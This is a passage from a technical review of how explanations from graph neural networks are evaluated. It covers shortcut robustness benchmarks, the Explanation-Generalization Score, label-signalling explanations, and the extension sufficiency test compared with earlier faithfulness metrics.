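The third test trains an explainer on one data setting and evaluates it on another. Xin and colleagues trained TopInG on BA-HouseOrGrid-nRnd with n = 4 and tested it at n = 2, 3, 5 and 6. Its accuracy stayed at 100% and its explanation AUC at 100 in every case.

Few of the test graphs are of a new type. Every combination of motifs that occurs at n = 2 or n = 3 also occurs at n = 4. At n = 5, three of the 15 types of positive graph are new, and they make up a fifth of the positive graphs. At n = 6, new types make up a third. The new types contain only more copies of familiar shapes.

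The test is also easier for an extractor than it may seem, because after two rounds of message passing on GIN, an edge's score depends only on its close surroundings. Adding a fifth house elsewhere in the graph therefore hardly affects the scores in the other four. It affects the classifier more, because the classifier combines information from all the nodes. Combinations that the generator leaves out, such as one house and three grids, would be a harder test. So would a base graph with more short cycles, because TopInG searches for structure that differs from the base.

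The same design could help explain GSAT's decline. Xin and colleagues' plot of AUC against n does not separate the effect of the training graphs from that of the test graphs. A tester could train GSAT at n = 1 and test it at n = 4. If its AUC hardly fell, the larger test graphs would not explain the decline, and the more likely cause would be what GSAT learns when it trains at higher n.

### Strengthening the shortcut

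Spurious-Motif varies the strength of a shortcut instead of the rationale: the higher b is, the more often the base matches the motif in training. Xin and colleagues report these results:

| Explainer | Backbone | AUC, b = 0.5 | AUC, b = 0.9 | Accuracy (%), b = 0.5 | Accuracy (%), b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | GIN | 78.15 ± 1.32 | 49.08 ± 3.66 | 45.49 | 37.61 |
| GSAT | GIN | 74.49 ± 4.46 | 65.25 ± 4.42 | 47.45 | 45.39 |
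| GMT-lin | GIN | 76.26 ± 5.07 | 69.08 ± 5.14 | 51.16 | 47.60 |
| TopInG | GIN | 79.50 ± 3.71 | 80.82 ± 4.22 | 52.22 | 50.21 |
| GSAT | CINpp | 78.20 ± 4.48 | 80.24 ± 3.66 | 74.70 | 65.90 |
| GMT-lin | CINpp | 83.23 ± 4.30 | 76.40 ± 2.38 | 73.16 | 68.60 |
| TopInG | CINpp | 95.08 ± 1.84 | 92.82 ± 2.45 | 79.30 | 77.68 |

DIR, which was designed to resist shortcuts, loses 29 points and ends at chance. TopInG's AUC changes by less than three points on either backbone. GSAT's AUC falls by nine points on GIN but rises by two on CINpp, so its stability depends on the backbone. The result for GMT-lin is less certain, because its AUC rose as the shortcut grew stronger in its designers' own tests on GIN.

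A stable explanation score does not guarantee good predictions. On GIN at b = 0.9, TopInG had an AUC of 80.82 but classified only half of the test graphs correctly, compared with a third expected from guessing. On CINpp, GSAT's AUC rose slightly between the two settings while its accuracy fell by almost nine points.

*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* repeats the explanation step, feeding the edge scores back into the trained network several times to try to filter out spurious edges with each pass. The paper proves that optimal solutions are consistent across passes and bases a fine-tuning method on this result.

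However, a consistent solution may not be optimal. A network trained at b = 0.9 may have learned to recognise the wheel-shaped base that usually accompanies one motif. Its scores for the wheel's edges could be high on every pass, and feeding the scores back would not lower them. The method will probably work best on shortcuts the network has learned only weakly, so a test should report the scores of base edges after each pass at both values of b.

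### Training a new network on the explanations

The fourth test asks whether explanations help a new network to generalise. Zhang and colleagues train one network normally and another with guidance from an explainer. The guided network pays a penalty whenever its output is sensitive to the features of nodes outside the explanation. Both networks then classify graphs from a different range of sizes, motif counts or other properties. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative improvement:

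EGS = 100% × (guided performance − normal performance) / normal performance.

Performance is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. If the normal network reaches 0.80 and the guided one 0.84, the EGS is 5%.

The experiment used the synthetic datasets described earlier, Triangle and Pentagon, and two molecular datasets, Mutag and Fluoride Carbonyl. With four ranges for each graph property, each synthetic dataset has 12 training ranges and each molecular dataset has 16. Five-fold cross-validation brings the number of training sets to 2 × 12 × 5 + 2 × 16 × 5 = 280. On each training set, the researchers trained ten networks for each of four backbones: one normal network, one guided by the annotation and eight guided by different post-hoc explainers. This gave 280 × 10 × 4 = 11,200 networks.

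The next table gives the EGS in percent when the annotation guides a GAT network. Each column is for one training range, ordered from the lowest quarter of the property to the highest.

| Dataset | Property | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Number of motif subgraphs | 3.59 | 3.41 | 3.06 | 10.58 |
| Pentagon | Number of motif subgraphs | 1.42 | 3.35 | 4.55 | 7.76 |
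| Triangle | Subgraph size | 8.70 | 3.55 | 4.47 | 6.43 |
| Pentagon | Subgraph size | 4.06 | 2.37 | 0.58 | 1.16 |

For both datasets, guidance helped most when the training graphs had the most motif subgraphs. The corresponding results for two molecular properties were also positive, but one was only 0.01%.

These values are probably too high, because each is the maximum over the three ranges not used for training. The average over those ranges would give a fairer estimate of the size of the effect. If guidance had no effect and the three results varied independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the maximum would still average about 2.5 points. But chance is unlikely to explain why all 32 published values are positive, since under the same assumptions that would happen only about once in 70 experiments. The benefit also depends on the backbone. On Fluoride Carbonyl, guidance from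 the annotation made GIN networks worse for two of the four training ranges.

Guidance from the post-hoc explainers helped less than guidance from the annotation. On Mutag, most of them had a positive EGS, although Input×Gradient had a negative EGS for two training ranges. On Triangle, many scored exactly zero, mainly because the researchers reduce each explainer's output to the most common connected pattern and mark every place where that pattern occurs. The pattern was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere on Triangle. All nodes then counted as important, so the penalty had no effect and the guided network was the same as the normal one. A score of zero may therefore be a result of the processing rather than the explainer.

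Reducing the explanations to one pattern would cause more trouble when rationales vary. On BA-HouseOrGrid, the most common pattern might be a house. In a graph with only a grid, the penalty would then train the new network to ignore the nodes that make the graph positive, even if the explainer had marked the grid correctly. Keeping each graph's own explanation, or allowing several patterns, would avoid this.

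Zhang and colleagues did not test intrinsic explainers, but the formula would work for them. A tester could use the node or edge scores from a trained GSAT or TopInG network to guide a new GAT. The result would measure how useful the highlighted nodes are to the new network, not whether the original network relied on them. An explainer that correctly exposed a shortcut in the original network would probably get a low EGS, because the shortcut would fail on the new graphs.

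## Testing whether the model uses what it highlights

An intrinsic explainer can classify graphs accurately and give stable explanations, yet highlight nodes that have nothing to do with the label. This can happen because the extractor sees the whole graph, so it can predict the label and encode it in the nodes it selects for the classifier. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them* that several common training objectives allow this. They also find such explanations in trained networks and design a test to detect them.

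### Signalling the label with a green or violet node

The example dataset, RBGV, contains 5,000 synthetic graphs. Each graph has up to 100 randomly connected red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node with no edges. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. The green and violet nodes appear in every graph, so they carry no information about the label.

In one example, a graph has six blue nodes, four red ones and a violet one. The extractor compares the numbers of blue and red nodes, then gives the violet node a score of 1 and every other node 0. The classifier has learned to associate violet with positive and green with negative, so it predicts the right label. A user would conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive, although the label depends on the network's count of red and blue nodes.

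The theorem assumes that every graph has a definite label and that the dataset has an anchor set, which contains one node for each class, with all of these nodes appearing in every graph. It also assumes that the extractor gives each node one of two scores and highlights at least one node per graph. Under these conditions, an extractor can highlight the anchor node for the true label, and a classifier can infer the label from that node. Together they reach the lowest possible expected loss under the objectives of GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN.

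In the proof, every prediction is right, so the classification loss is zero. Four of the five objectives penalise each highlighted node, and this penalty is lowest when only one node, the minimum, is highlighted. CAL has no such penalty, and its other terms can also reach zero.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem that these objectives favour minimal sufficient subgraphs, because the theorem assumes a classifier that labels every subgraph correctly. A single violet node is a negative graph because it doesn't have more blue nodes than red ones, so a classifier that labels it positive breaks that assumption.

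The theorem shows that label signalling can be optimal, but not that training will produce it. Highlighting one blue node in positive graphs and one red node in negative graphs would give the same loss. To signal the label, the extractor also needs information about the whole graph. The green node has no neighbours, so an ordinary message-passing network would give it the same vector in every graph. Azzolin and colleagues used the ACR backbone, which adds a summary of all nodes to every update. The two-round GIN in Xin and colleagues' tests has no such summary, so its extractor could signal only through edges near a motif, for instance by marking just the edge that joins a house to the base.

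### Why stability tests can miss the problem

Deleting random edges from an RBGV graph does not change the number of red or blue nodes, so the explanation stays the same. Azzolin and colleagues point out that the explanation changes only when the majority colour changes, which also changes the label. The explanation would also be stable on larger graphs if the extractor still counted correctly.

Running the extractor again on its own explanation may not reveal the problem either. If the test weights only the edges, the colour counts stay the same. If it weights the nodes, the result depends on the scores of the unhighlighted nodes. GSAT gives these nodes a score of r, which was 0.3 on RBGV. The six blue nodes then count as 1.8 and the four red ones as 1.2, so the extractor highlights violet again. SMGNN gives them a score of 0, so the counts tie and the extractor switches to green.

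Retraining with a new seed could reverse the meaning of the colours, because a network that uses green for positive graphs is equally good. A tester who looked at the explanations would notice this. But the explanations would differ in at most two elements, in graphs of up to 102 nodes, so the usual count of differing elements would still make the explainer seem very stable. Training a new network on the explanations would reveal more, because the new network would be penalised for using the red and blue nodes that determine the label.

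### The extension sufficiency test

Azzolin and colleagues designed the extension sufficiency test (EST) to detect explanations that omit something the network needs. It keeps the explanation R intact, removes parts of the remaining graph, and runs the whole explainer again, including the extractor. An extension is any subgraph G′ that contains R and lies within the input graph G. The score is the largest change in the prediction over all extensions:

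EST(R, G) = max d(g(G), g(G′)) for R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G.

Here g is the whole explainer and d measures the distance between two predictions. If d only records whether the predicted label changes, an explanation passes when no extension changes the label. This happens exactly when the explanation contains a prime implicant. A minimal sufficient subgraph therefore passes only if it is also a prime implicant.

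A graph usually has too many extensions to check, so the published experiments sample 50. Each node outside the explanation stays with probability 1/2, and so does each remaining edge outside it. The test rejects the explanation if any sample changes the predicted label or makes the prediction highly uncertain.

With so few samples, some explanations that signal the label pass. The next table gives the calculated chance that a positive RBGV graph loses its blue majority, which would expose a violet explanation.

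| Blue and red nodes | Chance in one sample | Chance in 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 38% | almost 100% |
| 60 and 40 | 2.8% | 76% |
| 70 and 30 | 0.004% | 0.2% |

This probably explains why EST rejected only about half of the explanations that Azzolin and colleagues knew to be label signals on RBGV. For GSAT, the share rose to about 65% as they increased the number of samples. Rejection rates are therefore comparable only if the tests used the same number of samples.

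### Results from ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues then trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN with their normal objectives, using settings that favour small explanations. MNISTsp contains digit graphs like those in MNIST-75sp. SST2P contains graphs of short texts with positive or negative sentiment. Each word is a node, and every graph also has an unconnected comma and full stop. The table omits DIR on MNISTsp and Mutag because its accuracy there was too low for the analysis.

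| Dataset | Explainer | Accuracy (%) | Explanation AUC | Rejected by EST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | – | 59.3 |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 | – | 70.2 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | – | 86.8 |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 82.5 | 2.4 |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 43.2 | 99.5 |
| Mutag | GSAT | 80.6 | – | 64.5 |
| Mutag | SMGNN | 77.9 | – | 75.2 |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | – | 0.0 |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | – | 49.5 |
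| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | – | 4.3 |

On MNISTsp, SMGNN classified most digits correctly, but its explanation AUC was below chance and EST rejected almost every explanation. In the published examples, SMGNN highlighted patches of background. GSAT did much better on the same data, highlighting the digit and some of the background. SMGNN did well on SST2P, where it picked out emotional words, so a design that fails on one dataset can work on another.

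GSAT's perfect result on SST2P is less impressive because GSAT gave nearly every word a score close to 1. The explanation was the whole text, so the test had nothing to remove.

The published RBGV examples, each from one seed, show different kinds of failure. SMGNN highlighted the green and violet nodes in negative graphs and nothing in positive ones. DIR highlighted the violet node in negative graphs and usually a single blue node in positive ones. GSAT highlighted about one red node in negative graphs and one blue node in positive ones. Those are the right colours, but highlighting them does not show that the network compares the number of red nodes with the number of blue nodes.

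These results don't show how often label signalling happens in normal use, because the size penalty for SMGNN on MNISTsp was 100 times as strong as in the same researchers' standard training, and DIR kept 1% of the nodes on RBGV instead of 50%.

Some rejections may also come from how scores are converted into subgraphs. In the published GSAT examples for Mutag, most atoms score between 0.8 and 0.9, but the explanation includes only atoms above 0.9. The classifier still receives the excluded atoms at more than 80% of full strength, so the subgraph is misleading even if the extractor isn't signalling anything. SMGNN's scores on MNISTsp and Mutag were so low that Azzolin and colleagues had to rescale them within each graph before applying a threshold.

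A high explanation AUC would not rule out the problem, because explanations that closely match the annotation can also be unfaithful.

### Comparison with earlier faithfulness metrics

To compare metrics, Azzolin and colleagues built a benchmark from networks whose explanations they knew to consist of irrelevant nodes. A good metric should reject these explanations. They also tested explanations they knew to contain everything relevant, which it should accept. The table gives the percentage rejected for GSAT.

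| Metric | Change to the input | Irrelevant: RBGV | Irrelevant: MNISTsp | Irrelevant: Mutag | Irrelevant: SST2P | Sufficient: RBGV | Sufficient: MNISTsp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Remove everything outside the explanation | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 | 1 | 1 |
| RFid− | Remove random edges outside it | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 | 0 | 15 |
| Suf | Replace the outside with that of another graph | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 | 78 | 35 |
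| Counterfactual fidelity | Replace the scores with random ones | 50 | 95 | 68 | 37 | 13 | 7 |
| EST | Remove random nodes and edges outside it | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 | 1 | 5 |

RFid− does badly on RBGV because removing edges does not affect the colour counts. Fid− should detect a violet explanation, since a violet node alone is a negative graph, but it can miss a green one because a green node alone still leads to the correct negative prediction.

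On RBGV, Suf rejected far more good explanations than bad ones. It takes the replacement from another graph with the same label. If the explanation is the violet node, the replacement also has a blue majority, so the prediction stays positive. But if the explanation correctly marks all six blue nodes of a small graph, the replacement might come from a graph with 30 blue nodes and 20 red ones. Only the 20 red nodes are copied, because the 30 blue ones belong to that graph's explanation. The new graph has six blue nodes and 20 red ones, so its true label is negative, and Suf rejects the explanation.

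Counterfactual fidelity matched EST on RBGV for GSAT, but for SMGNN it rejected only 5% of the irrelevant explanations, compared with 48% for EST. Necessity metrics cannot solve the problem either, because removing the violet node removes the classifier's signal, so the prediction changes and the node appears necessary.

One of EST's two main limits is that removing half of the surrounding nodes can produce a graph unlike anything in the training data, which alone may change the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues accept some false alarms because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation. Most earlier evaluations have the same weakness. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) lists 16 earlier papers that measured sufficiency, 14 of which did not account for unfamiliar graphs.

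EST also cannot detect redundant nodes or edges. Adding irrelevant edges to a sufficient explanation never makes it fail, and the whole graph always passes. Reports should therefore give the average size of the explanations along with the rejection rate.

### One house under the OR rule

EST handles redundant motifs better than explanation AUC does. Suppose a network follows the OR rule exactly, and a graph contains two planted houses and no accidental motifs. If the explanation is one complete house, every extension contains that house, so the prediction stays positive. The table applies the test to several explanations of this graph.

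| Marked edges | AUC against both houses | Result of EST |
|---|---|---|
| One complete house | 0.75 | pass |
| Both houses | 1.00 | pass |
| The triangle of each house | 0.75 | reject |
| The whole graph | 0.50 | pass |

EST distinguishes one house from two triangles, which AUC cannot. With two triangles, each house survives a random sample with probability 1/32, so about 94% of samples change the prediction.

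EST can also expose the size shortcut described earlier, in which a network predicts "positive" for any graph with more than 22 nodes. A graph with a 20-node base and two houses has 30 nodes. If the test keeps one house and removes about half of the other 25 nodes, the graph shrinks to about 17 or 18 nodes and the prediction becomes negative. EST would therefore reject the house, even though it matches the true rule.

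A rejection could also mean that the network responds badly to a damaged base. With synthetic data, a tester can check this by keeping all the planted motifs intact and removing only parts of the base. If the prediction still changes, missing motif edges are not the cause.

Graphs with label 0 should be evaluated separately. Under the OR rule, removing nodes and edges from such a graph cannot create a house or a grid, so any explanation passes if the network follows the rule. If half of the graphs have label 0, an overall rejection rate of 45% could mean that the test rejected 90% of the explanations for positive graphs.

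### How the choice of test changes the result

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that faithfulness metrics are not interchangeable. They prove that, for some networks and graphs, changing which alterations the test allows can move an explanation's score across the whole range. They also compared GSAT with LECI and CIGA, two networks designed to work across different data settings, on the Motif2 dataset. When the test could replace the surroundings or remove edges, LECI's sufficiency score was 81 and GSAT's was 78. When it could only remove edges, LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84. These gaps are small compared with the variation between seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence than the change in ranking.

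The same paper shows that common necessity metrics are insensitive to irrelevant edges. Enlarging GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% raised RFid+, one such metric, only from 18 to 21. A version of RFid+ that always deletes the same number of edges fell from 54 to 34, because each deletion is less likely to hit a relevant edge in a larger explanation. This version could compensate for EST's inability to detect redundant edges, but not under the OR rule, where an explanation that highlights one of two houses would score zero.

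Changing the architecture can improve faithfulness by limiting the information that reaches the classifier from outside the explanation. On the Motif-Size dataset, restricting GSAT's final summary to the highlighted part raised its faithfulness score from 60 to 65 without reducing accuracy. But forcing the scores of irrelevant edges to exactly zero cut accuracy from 90% to 54%. Neither change would prevent label signalling, because the signal is in the choice of highlighted nodes.

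Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that "removing an edge" can mean two things. Suppose a node averages messages from three neighbours, each with the value 3, and a test removes two of the edges. If the network recalculates the average, the remaining message gets full weight and the result is still 3. If the test only sets those two messages to zero, the remaining one keeps its weight of 1/3 and the result is 1.

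Di Mauro and colleagues ranked the edges once for each meaning and scored both rankings under each meaning. In 10 of the 11 combinations of dataset and backbone that used GCN or GATv2 (a newer version of GAT), the rankings' relative scores depended on the meaning used in the test. With GIN, which adds messages without rescaling them, both meanings gave the same result. Di Mauro and colleagues tested a post-hoc method, but anyone who runs EST on GCN or GATv2 should also state how the test removes edges.

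### Evaluation without annotations

EST needs no annotation, so it also works on real data where nobody knows the rationale. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, propose a broader framework with the same advantage. It has four measures:

- Stability is the similarity between repeated explanations of the same prediction by the same network.
- Pertinence compares removing edges in order of importance with removing them at random. It is the share of steps at which the explainer's order lowers the network's output more.
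- Effective compactness is the number of removals needed to change the prediction, up to a limit of 100.
- Time is how long the explainer takes.

Versions of pertinence and effective compactness for node features replace values instead of removing edges.

Nerini and colleagues tested eight post-hoc explainers on tasks that concern single nodes or edges. Six of them involve no randomness, so they had a stability of 1.00 regardless of quality. When the task was to predict a number for each node, Guided Backpropagation and Saliency both had perfect stability, but Guided Backpropagation had an edge pertinence of 1.00 and Saliency had 0.57. A random order would score about 0.5. The study includes no intrinsic explainers and no graph classification, so its recommended thresholds may not apply to GSAT or TopInG. A trained extractor that does not sample at test time would also automatically have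 a stability of 1.00.

Pertinence would also need care with label signals and varied rationales. In a version that removed nodes, deleting the violet node would immediately make the prediction uncertain, so a misleading explanation would score well. A correct explanation that marked one of two houses would score badly, because removing that house would not change the prediction and pertinence counts ties as failures. EST would do the opposite, rejecting the violet node and accepting the house.
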